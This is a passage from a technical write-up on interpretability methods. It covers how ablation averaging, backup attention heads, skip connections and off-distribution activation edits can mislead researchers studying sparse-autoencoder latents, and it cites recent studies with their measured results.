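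Removing a latent that helps the model copy a word lowers the score for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another, so averaging its effects across prompts can hide what it does. If a latent's effects in 64 contexts are mutually perpendicular and each has length 1, their average has length 0.125, and the latent seems to do almost nothing. Two latents could have the same effects in every context while their averages consisted mostly of noise. Li's output error avoids this problem because it compares the two removals on the same image before summing.

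### Backup pathways

A small change in the output can also mean that the model compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Removing all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each separately.

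To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the original heads, and rank components by how much their effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The same approach should work for latents. If removing latent j barely affects the output, a researcher can keep it removed, remove other latents one at a time, and see which have a larger effect than they did when j was present.

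Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they varied the strength of the neurons that accounted for most of the verdict. Of 81 later components, 52 counteracted those neurons' signal in the unedited model, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like a backup switching on. Weakening a latent in steps can help distinguish the two explanations, because proportional opposition gives a straight-line response, while a backup that switches on gives a bend.

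Under either explanation, the output understates what the latent contributed. The after-latents in step 3 are more reliable, because the researcher records them before later layers compensate. They can still mislead if another before-latent carries the same information through the bottleneck.

### Routes around the bottleneck

A skip connection carries activations past a bottleneck to a later part of the network. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (Guo, 2026) uses U-Nets, image networks in which skip connections link the encoder directly to the decoder. With all of these connections open, the network could still reconstruct images when Guo set the bottleneck's activation to zero. Good output from such a network doesn't show what the bottleneck preserved, so Guo closed the connections in the main experiments.

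A researcher who can't close the other route can edit each one separately. Let y be the bottleneck's output and s whatever goes around it. Removing a latent before both routes changes them to y′ and s′. The researcher then runs the later layers on (y′, s), on (y, s′) and on (y′, s′). In multi-head latent attention, the first run means removing the latent only from the input to W_down, while the residual stream and the positional key keep their original values. The three runs distinguish cases like these, where the numbers are made-up drops in the output:

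| How the feature reaches the output | Edit bottleneck only | Edit bypass only | Edit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bottleneck | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Around the bottleneck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either route is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the third run, the last case would look like a feature that the model doesn't use.

### Edits that push activations off distribution

An intervention is informative only if the model processes the edited activation much as it would process a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common intervention methods produce activations unlike any that arise from real inputs. These activations can be harmless, but they can also trigger computations that the model never performs on real text.

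Setting a neuron to zero can be a surprisingly large edit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false counterpart. The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use maps 10 to +1 and 6 to −1, so zero maps to −4, far outside the range between the true and false values. This is less of a problem for SAE latents, which are usually zero. But zeroing a latent can still leave an unnatural combination of active latents. For example, removing a "dog" latent from a token where a "poodle" latent stays active gives a vector that real text may never produce.

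A common check compares the edited activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied it to edits that changed the confidence a model stated in its answers. The edited vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Edits at a neighbouring token distorted the activations about as much but did not have the same effect on confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption did not cause the effect, but it does not show whether the effective edits worked through the model's normal mechanism.

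Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that an edited activation's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether the edit works for the right reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edited activations, then tried to identify the edits that produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. Distance to the nearest natural activations identified these edits with an AUC of at most 0.62. On one of the two tasks, the AUC was below 0.5 in every model, so the edits that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to natural activations than the other edits.

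A better check was to hold every later neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then see whether the edit still worked. This check had an AUC of 0.82 or more when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on such out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% for one kind of edit, in which an optimizer searched for a direction that changed the answer without using the main direction. The risk is probably lower when removing a single latent, because that involves no such search. However, Liu and Chen did not test SAE latents.
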